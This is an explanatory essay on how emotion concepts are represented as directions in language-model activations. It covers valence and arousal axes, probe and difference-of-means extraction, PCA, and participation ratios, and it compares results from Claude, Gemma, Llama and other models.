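# The geometry of emotion representations in language models, and how far it depends on the choice of axes

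## Emotion vectors, valence and arousal: the basic ideas

An emotion vector is a direction in a language model's internal activations that corresponds to one emotion concept, such as fear or joy. Researchers extract these vectors and compare their arrangement with psychologists' maps of human emotion. Much of the later work builds on *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), who studied 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They report that the main differences among the vectors roughly follow valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how activated or calm it is), two properties familiar from psychology. Later studies on models with public weights recovered valence well and arousal less reliably.

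This research concerns how a model represents the concept of an emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues write that their findings do not imply that language models have any subjective experience of emotions. The geometry describes measured vectors, so researchers can study it without taking a view on what, if anything, a model feels.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a list of numbers that changes from layer to layer, and the list at a given layer is the token's activation there. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) examines Gemma-2-27B, a Google model with 46 layers and 4,608 numbers in each activation. A list of two numbers can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper. Similarly, an activation in Gemma-2-27B is a point in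 a space with 4,608 dimensions, where lengths and angles work as they do on paper.

Current language models are mostly transformers, a design in which a layer adds to the list instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. At any depth it is the sum of the token's original embedding (the vector that stands for the token before any layer has acted) and the outputs of all the layers so far. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, writes the work of one layer as two additions:

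x_mid = x + A(x)

x_next = x_mid + F(x_mid)

Here x is the layer's input vector. A is the attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and F is the feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Because each layer only adds to the stream, its contribution stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A vector added by hand at layer 20 can therefore affect the computation at layer 40.

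### Directions, projection and cosine similarity

Interpretability researchers often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a review, defines a feature as a direction that corresponds to an interpretable concept. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, contrast this "linear representation hypothesis" with the view that concepts form curved structures, which no single direction fully describes.

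Suppose a toy model represents each token with two numbers, and its emotion vectors are joy (4, 3), excitement (3, 4), distress (−3, 4) and sadness (−3, −4). Each vector has length 5, since the square root of 4² + 3² is 5.

Cosine similarity measures how far two arrows point the same way, whatever their lengths. One multiplies the matching coordinates, adds the products, and divides by the two lengths:

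- joy and excitement: (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5) = 0.96
- joy and distress: (4×(−3) + 3×4) / (5×5) = 0
- joy and sadness: (4×(−3) + 3×(−4)) / (5×5) = −0.96

A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular, and −1 means opposite. Emotion vectors mostly behave as expected. In Gemma, Hollowell found a cosine of 0.987 between "afraid" and "scared" and 0.977 between "joyful" and "happy". In Claude, joy and sadness have a negative cosine. Two random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so values close to 1 are very unlikely to arise by chance.

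Projection measures how far an activation extends along a direction. Take a token whose activation is (10, 5). Its projection on joy is (10×4 + 5×3) / 5 = 11, and its projection on distress is (10×(−3) + 5×4) / 5 = −2. Researchers use projections to measure how strongly a concept is represented at a token. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language summary of the Claude study, gives the example of a user who says they have taken a dose of Tylenol. As the dose increases towards a life-threatening level, the projection on "afraid" rises and the projection on "calm" falls, though little in the prompt changes except a number.

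Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. It tests whether the model's output depends on information that a projection shows only to be present. Adding joy (4, 3) to the activation (10, 5) gives (14, 8). The projection on joy rises from 11 to 16, while the projection on distress stays at −2 because the two directions are perpendicular. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between pairs of activities and converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector at the tokens that named an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

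### Why a text predictor would have emotion vectors

In most studies, an emotion vector is the model's average activation on text that depicts one emotion, minus its average activation across texts for all the emotions studied. The subtraction removes what the texts have in common, such as being short stories, and leaves what is specific to that emotion.

It makes sense for a language model to represent emotions, because keeping track of them helps it predict text. Its initial training consists of predicting what comes next in a vast body of text, most of it written by people. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that a frustrated customer phrases a reply differently from a satisfied one, and that a desperate character in a story makes different choices from a calm one.

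This argument rests on plausibility, but some evidence supports it. Hollowell studied Gemma-2-27B as a base model, trained to predict text but not yet trained as a chat assistant, and found much the same arrangement as in Claude. Assistant training therefore cannot be what creates it. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) recovered the valence pattern in two much smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, so it is not peculiar to Claude or to very large models. However, Claude wrote the stories used in the Gemma-2-27B study, so strictly speaking Hollowell measured how Gemma represents emotion as Claude portrays it in fiction.

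The Claude result did not surprise Sofroniew and colleagues. They expected that a simple embedding model, applied to the same stories or even to the emotion words alone, might show similar structure, and they treat the geometry as a sanity check on their vectors.

### Valence, arousal and Russell's circle

The human side of the comparison is older, and Hollowell traces it to Charles Osgood's studies of word meaning in the 1950s, in which evaluation (good or bad) and activity were among the leading dimensions of people's judgements. Language-model studies usually cite the map in *A Circumplex Model of Affect* (Russell, 1980). Russell, a psychologist, argued that emotions lie around a circle in a plane, rather than on separate scales for sadness, tension and so on. The horizontal axis runs from displeasure to pleasure, and the vertical axis from sleep to high arousal. A circular ordering of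 this kind is called a "circumplex".

To test the idea, Russell gave 36 students 28 emotion words and asked them to sort the words into eight categories, such as excitement, distress and contentment. The students also arranged the eight categories around a circle so that opposites faced each other. Ten of the 36 produced exactly the order he had predicted. He then used the sorting to compute an angle for each word. This procedure assumes a circle, so he also had 34 other students group the words by similarity and fed the result to a scaling method that does not assume one. The two maps were nearly the same.

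Six of his words appear below. The angles are Russell's. The coordinates follow from them if one gives the circle a radius of 1.

| Word | Angle | Pleasure | Arousal | Excitement (+) to depression (−) | Distress (+) to contentment (−) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 7.8° | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.80 | −0.60 |
| Excited | 48.6° | 0.66 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Tense | 92.8° | −0.05 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
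| Sad | 207.5° | −0.89 | −0.46 | −0.95 | 0.30 |
| Tired | 267.7° | −0.04 | −1.00 | −0.73 | −0.68 |
| Calm | 316.2° | 0.72 | −0.69 | 0.02 | −1.00 |

The centre of the circle stands for a neutral state. Russell thought a disk was a better image than a ring, because moderate feelings fall between the centre and the rim.

Anger and fear are close together on this map because both are unpleasant and activated, yet people easily tell them apart. The usual proposal for separating them is to add a third dimension, dominance, which is how far a person feels in control rather than submissive. Russell and Albert Mehrabian found in 1977 that people rate emotion words on dominance reliably, but by 1980 Russell was arguing that it describes the causes or consequences of an emotion rather than the emotion itself.

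### One point, two sets of coordinates

The last two columns of the table describe the same six points with the axes rotated by 45°. "Excited" was a mixture of pleasure (0.66) and arousal (0.75), but on the rotated axes it is almost pure excitement (1.00) with a trace of distress (0.06). "Happy" changes from nearly pure pleasure to a mixture.

A basis is a set of axes used to write points as coordinates. Rotating the basis changes the points' coordinates but not the distances or angles between them. For example, the cosine similarity of "excited" and "sad" is −0.93 in both halves of the table. Russell concluded that the two descriptions are "complementary, not contradictory", though not all psychologists have agreed that the axes can be chosen so freely.

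### Principal components

Pleasure and arousal are appealing axes because people understand them. Principal component analysis (PCA) instead picks axes by a numerical rule that doesn't depend on meaning. It treats the 171 emotion vectors as points, shifted so that their average is at the origin. The first principal component, or PC1, is the direction along which the points are most spread out, meaning that their projections onto it have the largest variance (the average squared distance from their mean). PC2 is the direction of greatest spread among those perpendicular to PC1. Each later component is the direction of greatest spread perpendicular to all the earlier ones, until no spread remains.

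The variances along all the components add up to the total variance of the cloud, so each component has a share of the total. In a flat cloud with a variance of 8 lengthwise and 2 across, PC1 has a share of 80% and PC2 has 20%. For the emotion vectors in Gemma, Hollowell reports shares of 26.7%, 13.4% and 11.6% for the first three components. A centred cloud of 171 points can vary in at most 170 perpendicular directions, and an even spread would give each about 0.6%, far less than PC1's share. Still, PC1 and PC2 together account for only about 40% of the variance. As a rough human comparison, Russell had 343 students rate how well each of 28 words described their current feelings, and two components accounted for 45.8% of the variance in the ratings.

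Researchers have to name the components that PCA finds. In Gemma, PC1 has "terrified", "hysterical" and "frightened" at one end and "optimistic", "kind" and "cheerful" at the other, and researchers call it valence because of this ordering. The sign is also arbitrary, so Hollowell had to decide in advance which emotions would count as the positive end. Researchers usually check a name by comparing the component with people's ratings of the same words. For Claude, the correlation (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none) was 0.81 between PC1 and human valence ratings and 0.66 between PC2 and human arousal ratings, over the 45 words that had ratings. The match between components and named properties can be loose. For example, Sofroniew and colleagues found arousal in a mixture of PC2 and PC3 that varied with the layer.

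### Dimension, shape and axes

A scatter plot of emotion words on PC1 and PC2, with joy on the right, fear on the left and calm at the bottom, seems to show three separate things: that the space is two-dimensional, that it is circular, and that its axes are valence and arousal. Evidence for one may not support the others.

To judge how many dimensions the vectors need, we have to look at how much variance each principal component explains, because a plot on paper has two dimensions whatever the data are like. In Gemma, PC2 and PC3 explain similar shares (13.4% and 11.6%), so there is no obvious reason to stop at two dimensions.

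Even once a plane has been chosen, the emotions plotted on it could form a ring, fill a disk, or take some other shape. Choi and Weber note that psychologists increasingly favour a V, with neutral states at the bottom and strong feelings, pleasant or unpleasant, high on the two arms. All three shapes take exactly two dimensions, so counting dimensions cannot distinguish them. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports a circular arrangement like Russell's, but on a plane whose axes came from the model's own valence and arousal ratings of 27 emotion words, so the axes were chosen before anyone looked at the shape.

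Whether any axes are special is the hardest of the three to tell from a picture. If the emotions were spaced evenly around a perfect circle, the variance would be equal in every direction of the plane, and PCA would not favour valence and arousal over the 45° alternative in the table. If those axes were special, it would have to be for some other reason, perhaps how the model computes with them. A privileged basis is a set of axes made special by the model's own computation or training. Elhage and colleagues argue that the residual stream does not have one, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that acts on it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Their argument concerns the raw coordinates, which are 4,608 numbers in Gemma's case. It does not rule out that valence and arousal, as directions within that space, play a part in the computation that a rotated pair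 would not.

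## How a probe finds an emotion direction

Any claim about how emotion vectors are arranged depends on how researchers obtained the vectors. They usually use a probe, a simple and typically linear model that predicts a property from activations. A linear probe for fear defines one direction in activation space, and the further an activation extends along it, the more likely the text is to involve fear. But two fitting methods can produce different directions from the same activations, so some of the geometry could come from the method rather than the language model.

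### The recipe used on Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 one-paragraph stories for each combination of 171 emotion words and 100 topics, or 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in all. Every emotion gets the same topics, so the vector for grief shouldn't partly represent a topic such as hospitals. The stories also leave out the emotion word.

The stories then went back through the model. For each story, Sofroniew and colleagues averaged the residual stream over all tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If h(t) is the activation at token t, the calculation at a given layer is:

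a(s) = average of h(t) over the tokens t ≥ 50 of story s

m(e) = average of a(s) over the 1,200 stories for emotion e

v(e) = m(e) − average of m over all 171 emotions

This is the difference-of-means method, and v(e) is the raw emotion vector.

The last subtraction makes the 171 vectors add up to zero, so some of them must point away from others, giving those pairs negative cosines. Suppose that happy stories average (5, 1), sad stories (5, −1) and neutral text (3, 0). Subtracting the mean of the two emotions, (5, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. Subtracting the neutral average instead leaves (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6, although the distance between happy and sad is 2 in both cases.

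The choice of baseline matters when comparing studies. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, subtracted the neutral average when extracting vectors from stories that small models had written. No model gave a negative cosine between opposite emotions, and the lowest value for happy and sad was 0.322. Jeong suggests that a weak valence structure may exist, but that anisotropy, the tendency of activations to lie within a narrow cone, compresses the cosines into the positive range. The choice of baseline could also explain much of this result.

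Sofroniew and colleagues found that things other than emotion sometimes affected the raw vectors' scores, so they added a cleaning step. They collected activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and computed the principal components, keeping the top ones until these explained 50% of the variance. Calling those components u₁ to uₖ, each of length 1, the cleaned vector is:

v_clean(e) = v(e) − (u₁·v(e)) u₁ − … − (uₖ·v(e)) uₖ

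Each subtracted term is the part of v(e) that lies along one neutral component. The method subtracts these parts because directions along which neutral text varies a lot probably reflect things like format or subject matter. Sofroniew and colleagues report that cleaning reduced token-to-token noise and that their qualitative findings also hold for the raw vectors.

But cleaning also removes any emotional difference that lies along the same direction as a nuisance. In the toy model of the previous section, joy was (4, 3) and distress was (−3, 4), at right angles. If the vertical axis were a neutral component, cleaning would leave (4, 0) and (−3, 0), which point in opposite directions. The effect is milder in thousands of dimensions. In Gemma-2-27B, Hollowell found that cleaning removed 18% of the variance of the raw vectors.

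### Mean differences and fitted classifiers

A logistic-regression probe starts from the labels. It gives each emotion a weight vector w(e) and a constant b(e), and turns an activation h into probabilities:

P(e | h) = exp(w(e)·h + b(e)) / sum of exp(w(e′)·h + b(e′)) over all emotions e′

Training adjusts the weights until the probe gives the correct labels high probability. The weight vectors are directions, like the emotion vectors, but training fits them to tell emotions apart, so a small difference between emotions can get a large weight if it is reliable.

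Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) shows the contrast with difference of means in a single formula. For two classes with averages μ₁ and μ₂, the direction is

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much activations vary within a class and which coordinates vary together. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the mean difference in directions where the activations are noisy.

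Suppose fearful and calm texts differ on average by (1, 1). Within each group, the first coordinate has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Multiplying the mean difference by the inverse covariance scales its first coordinate by 1/4 and leaves the second unchanged, so the discriminant direction is (0.25, 1). The mean difference is at 45° to the first axis and the discriminant direction is at 76°, so they are 31° apart.

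Suppose that neutral text varies in the same way. The first coordinate would account for 4/5 of its variance, above the 50% threshold, so the cleaning step would remove that coordinate. The cleaned vector would be (0, 1), at 90°. Cleaning resembles LDA, but it deletes noisy directions, while LDA only shrinks them.

The table compares the three directions. The accuracies assume bell-shaped noise, equal numbers of fearful and calm texts, and a cut-off halfway between the two averages.

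| Method | Direction | Angle | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 1) | 45° | 67% |
| Linear discriminant | (0.25, 1) | 76° | 71% |
| Difference of means, cleaned | (0, 1) | 90° | 69% |

With enough data of this kind, logistic regression would find the discriminant direction too. The directions differ by up to 45°, but their accuracies differ by only four percentage points, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to which direction it has found.

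The discriminant is the best detector, but the mean difference has a clearer meaning for steering, because adding (1, 1) to the average calm activation gives the average fearful one, and no multiple of (0.25, 1) does that. The mean difference is also the more natural choice for studying geometry, since distances between raw emotion vectors are then distances between average activations. It also doesn't require estimating a covariance matrix, which for Gemma-2-27B has about 10.6 million separate entries and takes a great deal of text to estimate. Jeong had three passages per emotion for models that read prewritten text, which is far too few for LDA without further assumptions.

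### An accurate probe that failed on ordinary text

Sofroniew and colleagues' story vectors respond to whichever emotion is relevant to the current stretch of text. They fit one logistic-regression probe to test whether Claude also keeps a lasting record of how a character feels, even while the character is talking about something else.

The "mixed" probe is a single classifier trained on dialogues from five conditions together, each with a preamble that described a character's emotional state. Its task was to pick the right emotion out of 15, so random guessing would be correct 6.7% of the time. A tenth of the data was held back for testing.

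| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Emotion expressed naturally | 0.713 |
| Emotion hidden | 0.760 |
| Unexpressed, neutral topic | 0.386 |
| Unexpressed, character writes a story | 0.760 |
| Unexpressed, character discusses other people | 0.826 |

Even the worst score is almost six times the guessing rate. But when Sofroniew and colleagues ran the probe over a large collection of natural documents, the scores were very low overall, and the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content. They concluded that the probe may have overfitted to quirks of its training data.

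The test set couldn't reveal this, because the held-back dialogues came from the same prompts as the training dialogues. Any accidental cue that identified the emotion in one set would also identify it in the other. The accuracies look a little suspicious, because the probe did better when characters hid an emotion than when they expressed it naturally. The preamble could be a source of cues, since it describes the emotion in words and attention can carry information from it to later tokens.

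So high accuracy on held-out data from the same source shows that some direction separates the labels in that source, but that direction may not correspond to the emotion in other data, and here it apparently didn't.

I can't attribute the mixed probe's poor result to logistic regression alone, because that probe also had different data and a harder target than the story vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that if Claude represents a lasting emotional state, the representation is either nonlinear or implicit in the keys and values that attention uses to look up earlier tokens. In either case, a linear probe on the residual stream would not find it.

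### How much the procedure matters

Hollowell kept both the raw and the cleaned vectors for Gemma, so each set can be compared with human ratings. At the main analysis layer, cleaning raised the valence correlation from 0.681 to 0.720 and the arousal correlation from 0.619 to 0.668. These changes are small, and the comparison uses only 45 rated words. Hollowell's 95% interval for the cleaned valence correlation runs from 0.54 to 0.85.

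But cleaning doesn't always help. Hollowell also built vectors from Gemma's token embeddings, before any layer had processed them. Cleaning those vectors raised the valence correlation from 0.378 to 0.479 but lowered the arousal correlation from 0.282 to 0.179.

The choice of tokens can change the directions almost completely while leaving their arrangement largely unchanged. Sofroniew and colleagues used dialogues to extract one set of vectors for the speaker's emotion and another for the other person's emotion. The two vectors for the same emotion were nearly perpendicular, but the cosines between pairs of the 171 emotions were similar in both sets. Claude therefore seems to have two copies of much the same layout in different parts of activation space.

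Hollowell cites *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) for the finding that implementation choices can reduce agreement between studies to a correlation of about 0.02 to 0.03. Jeong measured agreement with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares two sets of vectors by their pairwise similarities, so their axes don't need to match. The method computes the cosine for every pair of emotions in each set, ranks the pairs by cosine, and correlates the two rankings. A result of 1 means that both sets order the pairs identically, and 0 means that the orderings are unrelated.

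Jeong ran several extraction procedures on two models:

| What Jeong set out to vary | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads passages, or writes its own stories | 0.091 | 0.355 |
| Eight details of the story-writing procedure | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| 16-bit or 8-bit numbers | 0.215 | 0.527 |

The 0.02 to 0.03 comes from the middle row, and the comparison is between two procedures that Jeong applied to the same model, not between the results of two research groups. The eight details were:

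- five prompt templates or one
- ten samples or one
- always choosing the most probable next token, or sampling at random
- a limit of 256 or 100 tokens
- reading the activation halfway through the generated text or at its last token
- using the middle layer or the layer that best separates the emotions
- applying the chat format or not
- subtracting a neutral average or the average over all emotions

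All eight changed at once, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them mattered, as Jeong acknowledges. My guess is that the number of samples did, because a vector from a single story reflects whatever that story happened to be about, and two sets of mostly random vectors would also correlate at about zero. Repeating the one-sample procedure would show how closely its results match from run to run. Without that comparison, it is hard to separate the effect of the procedure from noise.

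The other rows have problems too. The comparison between reading and writing also changes the layer, the token position and the baseline, so it doesn't isolate that difference. The paper is also inconsistent about one of the procedures in the middle row, which uses 8-bit numbers according to the text and 16-bit numbers according to a figure caption. The caption is probably right, because if the text were, the middle and bottom rows would be the same comparison and should have the same values.

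In the same paper, Jeong applied one fixed procedure to the chat-trained versions of five model families, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and agreement between any two models ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. Different models measured in the same way were far more alike than one model measured in two ways. Every model was given the same passages, so accidental differences among the passages may explain some of that agreement. Jeong left out a sixth family, Gemma-3 1B, whose base version agreed with the others at only about 0.2. Its activations on unrelated neutral sentences pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.997, which left little room for differences between emotions.

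I think these results are a reason to distrust comparisons between studies that use different procedures, especially studies with few texts per emotion. They don't show that emotion geometry is arbitrary. The Claude recipe averages over 1,200 stories per emotion, which should remove most of the noise from any single story.

### Checks on a direction

The most basic check is to apply the vector to text that wasn't used to make it. Sofroniew and colleagues did this with web documents, books and chat logs, and report that the passages with the highest projections illustrated the right emotion, but the mixed probe failed this test.

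Hollowell measured this for Gemma, using 47,274 documents. All 171 vectors scored higher on their own stories than on natural text, by at least 1.01 standard deviations and typically by about 2. Because the vectors were derived from those stories, this is limited evidence, and the locations of the highest scores are more informative. For 52.6% of the vectors, the single highest-scoring token was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". Eight of the ten vectors in the joy family scored highest on the same digit, which was part of an anonymised name in a chat log. The surrounding passages usually fit the emotion, so the vectors seem to detect emotional passages but not the exact word that carries the emotion. Random directions scored highest on numerals, punctuation, spaces or function words more often, 66.0% of the time against 51.5% for the emotion vectors.

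A harder test uses situations that imply an emotion without naming it. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 12 such prompts, including one from a user whose dog had died that morning, and the vector for the intended emotion generally had a high cosine with the model's activation. Hong (2026) repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, and the intended emotion ranked first among 12 candidates in 9 of the 12 cases. That count is somewhat uncertain, because Hong's plots show "cosine similarities" of up to 2. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so the scores must lack some normalisation.

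The test failed in Gemma, where the intended emotion ranked first in none of the 12 cases. Hollowell found that some vectors scored high on every prompt. Subtracting each vector's average score put the intended emotion in the top 15 in all 12 cases, but Hollowell made that correction after seeing the failure and doesn't count it as a result. Hollowell also took the activations from the end of the user's message, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues took them just before the assistant's reply, where Claude's emotion scores better predict the reply.

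Label shuffling tests whether a match could be luck. Hollowell randomly reassigned the human ratings among the 45 words 5,000 times, and no shuffle matched the real correlation for either valence or arousal, so the match is very unlikely to be due to chance. One could also shuffle the emotion labels on the training texts and refit the probe to see how well it does when there is nothing to learn. But this wouldn't have exposed the mixed probe, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and the accidental cues. Accuracy on shuffled labels would have dropped to 6.7%, and the mixed probe would have looked excellent by comparison.

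The last check is steering. In a study of extraction methods, Jeong used a separate emotion classifier to score the steered text, and the scores shifted in the expected direction in 37 of 40 scenarios. With GPT-2, doubling the strength of steering towards calm cut the classifier's probability of anger from 0.945 to 0.041. Steering too strongly can ruin the text, so a change in output is weak evidence unless the output still makes sense.

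When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude with emotion vectors, those that were more active on preferred activities also tended to make activities more attractive, with a correlation of 0.85 across 35 emotions. When Hong steered Llama, the correlation was −0.962, so vectors associated with preference tended to reduce it. Hong's explanation is that positive steering made Llama rate unsafe activities so much lower that the average fell. But the changes in Llama were tiny, between about −5 and +1 Elo points, compared with hundreds in Claude. Hong also steered at one layer, while Sofroniew and colleagues used several. The Llama vectors passed most of the tests of reading emotion, but this experiment doesn't establish that they control it in the way Claude's do.

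Steering also can't identify the exact direction a model uses. In the worked example, the mean difference and the discriminant have a cosine of 0.86, so a step along either one moves the activation 86% as far along the other. Steering along either would therefore probably work, even if the model's later layers used only one of them.

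## How many dimensions the emotion vectors span

There is strong evidence that valence is a leading axis of a model's emotion vectors, but poor evidence that two axes are enough to describe them, because about 60% of the variance lies outside the plane of valence and arousal in both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemma-2-27B. Descriptions of this research often say that the vectors lie in that plane, which combines three claims. The first is that the vectors vary much more along two axes than along any others, which can be checked by comparing each axis's share of the variance. The second is that ignoring the other axes would lose little, and this depends on how much variance is left over. The third is that the two leading axes match what people mean by valence and arousal, which only human ratings can show.

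### Components and families in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues report in a figure caption that PC1 explains 26% of the variance in Claude's 171 emotion vectors and PC2 explains 15%, but the axis labels in their figures read 27% and 14%. Both pairs add up to 41%, so the discrepancy matters little here.

PC1 runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and PC2 runs from serene and reflective states to anger and playfulness. For the 45 rated words, the correlations given earlier were 0.81 between PC1 and valence and 0.66 between PC2 and arousal. Squaring them gives the share of variation that a straight-line fit accounts for, which is 66% for PC1 and 44% for PC2. Fear may partly explain why arousal accounts for less than half of the variation in PC2. People rate terror as highly activated, but in Claude fear marks one end of PC1, while anger and playfulness mark the active end of PC2.

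Sofroniew and colleagues also grouped the vectors with k-means, an algorithm that places k centres among the points, then repeatedly assigns each point to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its points until nothing changes. With k set to 10, one cluster contained joy, excitement and elation, another sadness, grief and melancholy, and another anger, hostility and frustration. The researchers chose the number ten, so the result doesn't mean that Claude has ten kinds of emotion. But the clusters are relevant to the number of dimensions, because ten centres can differ from one another in up to nine independent directions. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the vectors encode content specific to each cluster as well as valence and arousal.

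### The same measurements in Gemma

Hollowell tried to change as little as possible besides the model. The study reused every setting the Claude paper discloses, including the list of emotions, the story prompt and the rule for averaging tokens. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Hollowell had Claude write 205,200 new ones. The Claude paper describes its main layer only as about two-thirds of the way through the model, so Hollowell used layer 31 of 46 in Gemma. Hollowell read ten stories for each of 30 emotions and judged that 298 of the 300 clearly depicted the intended emotion, but nobody else repeated the check. Hollowell's paper lists outcomes that would have counted as failure, such as leading components that blended valence with arousal, but Hollowell set no numerical thresholds in advance.

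The first two components explained 26.7% and 13.4% of the variance, close to Claude's shares, and PC3 explained 11.6%. PC1 correlated with human valence at 0.72 (95% interval 0.54 to 0.85) and PC2 with human arousal at 0.67 (0.48 to 0.80). Claude's values fall inside both intervals, so 45 words are too few to tell the two models apart. The cross-correlations were close to zero, at −0.13 for PC1 with arousal and −0.02 for PC2 with valence. They would have been large if the components had been a rotated blend of valence and arousal.

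Hollowell nonetheless does not count arousal as replicated, because its match with PC2 depends on the layer and on using the full word list. The valence result holds without those conditions.

The families also reappeared in Gemma, though their boundaries varied between runs because k-means starts from random centres. Hollowell compared groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of items belongs together. A value of 1 means identical groupings, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Across 50 runs, Gemma's groupings averaged 0.686 with one another and 0.660 with Claude's published grouping, so they resembled Claude's almost as closely as they resembled each other. The joy, anger and fear families matched best.

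### The participation ratio

A long list of variance shares is hard to compare between models, so researchers often condense it into a single number called the participation ratio. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances along the principal components, which are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Then:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If k components have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is k. For example, a cloud with variances of 5 and 5 has a ratio of 2, while one with variances of 8 and 2 has a ratio of 10² / (8² + 2²) = 1.47, or about one and a half dimensions.

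The three published shares are enough to confine Gemma's ratio to a range. The bounds that follow are this author's arithmetic, not Hollowell's. Dividing every variance by the total turns the formula into 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. The first three shares contribute 0.0715, 0.0179 and 0.0135, or about 0.103 in all. The other 167 components have 0.483 of the variance between them, and two extreme cases set the limits:

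- **Most even:** If all 167 have equal shares, they add 0.483² / 167 = 0.0014. The ratio is then 1 / 0.104 = 9.6.
- **Most concentrated:** No later component can exceed PC3's share of 0.116. Four components of that size and a fifth of 0.019 would use up the remainder, adding 0.054. The ratio is then 1 / 0.157 = 6.4.

So Gemma's value must lie between about 6 and 10. Only two shares are published for Claude, and the same reasoning gives a range of about 6 to 11.

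PC1 and PC2 account for 40.1% of the variance in Gemma's emotion vectors, which leaves 59.9% outside their plane. PCA picks the plane that captures the most variance, so a plane built from human ratings of valence and arousal would leave out at least as much. Projecting the vectors onto the PC1-PC2 plane preserves on average only 40% of the squared distance between two emotions, so two words that appear close together on a scatter plot can be far apart in the full space.

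In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) later measured the ratio in six Gemma 2 models, about two-thirds of the way through each model's layers. "Tuned" models were trained further to follow instructions.

| Gemma 2 model | PC1 share | PC1 and PC2 together | PC1 with valence | PC2 with arousal | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
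| 2B base | 32% | 44% | 0.711 | 0.499 | 6.90 |
| 2B tuned | 32% | 45% | 0.764 | 0.363 | 6.88 |
| 9B base | 30% | 44% | 0.715 | 0.577 | 7.34 |
| 9B tuned | 29% | 43% | 0.777 | 0.554 | 7.61 |
| 27B base | 27% | 40% | 0.720 | 0.668 | 8.39 |
| 27B tuned | 27% | 40% | 0.772 | 0.578 | 8.27 |

The value of 8.39 for the 27B base model is within the bounds. Resampling the stories changed PC1's share by only about 0.09 percentage points, so the particular stories Claude wrote do not explain the differences between model sizes. Hollowell had predicted that larger models would concentrate more variance on PC1, but they concentrated less. Model size may not be the cause, because Google trained the 2B and 9B models to imitate a larger model and trained the 27B model from scratch.

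This table is the best evidence that how well the axes match human ratings is separate from how much variance they carry. The 2B tuned model has the largest share of variance in the plane but the weakest correlation with arousal, while the 27B base model has the smallest share and the strongest correlation. The valence correlation barely changes with model size, although PC1's share falls by about five points.

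The participation ratio squares each component's share of the variance, so small components add little to it, even when there are many of them. A ratio of 8.39 therefore doesn't mean that eight components contain all the variance. In the most even case above, the ratio was 9.6, but the first ten components would contain only 54% of the variance. The ratio is better for comparing clouds than for deciding how many components to keep.

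### A study with dominance in second place

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, found a different second axis. They studied base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2, along with Ministral 8B, using a synthetic dataset of neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions. Its nine categories are sad, happy, fear, anger, disgust, envy, excitement, surprise and neutral. They averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens, subtracted the overall mean, and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the same axes as PCA.

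The components therefore describe variation among sentences, while those for Claude and Gemma describe variation among the averages for each emotion. Sentences can vary in far more directions than nine averages, which can differ in at most eight. Reichman and colleagues kept 50 dimensions for comparing datasets and used 40 for steering. Both numbers were practical choices, not estimates of how many dimensions emotion has.

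They named the first four components from the order in which the emotions fell along each:

| Component | One end | Other end | Proposed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | happy, surprise, excitement | anger, fear | valence |
| PC2 | fear, sadness | happy, surprise | dominance |
| PC3 | excitement, happy, envy | anger, fear | approach or avoidance |
| PC4 | surprise, fear | happy, neutral | arousal |

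Happy and fear are at opposite ends of all four components, so the names depend on where only seven other emotions fall. The case for calling PC2 dominance is especially weak. Dominance matters in psychology largely because it separates anger from fear, but Reichman and colleagues do not list anger at either end of PC2. They did not correlate the components with human ratings, and they describe the resemblance to psychological dimensions as inexact. However, the order of the emotions is fairly consistent between models. For PC2, the other four models' average rank correlations with the Llama base model were between 0.78 and 0.86.

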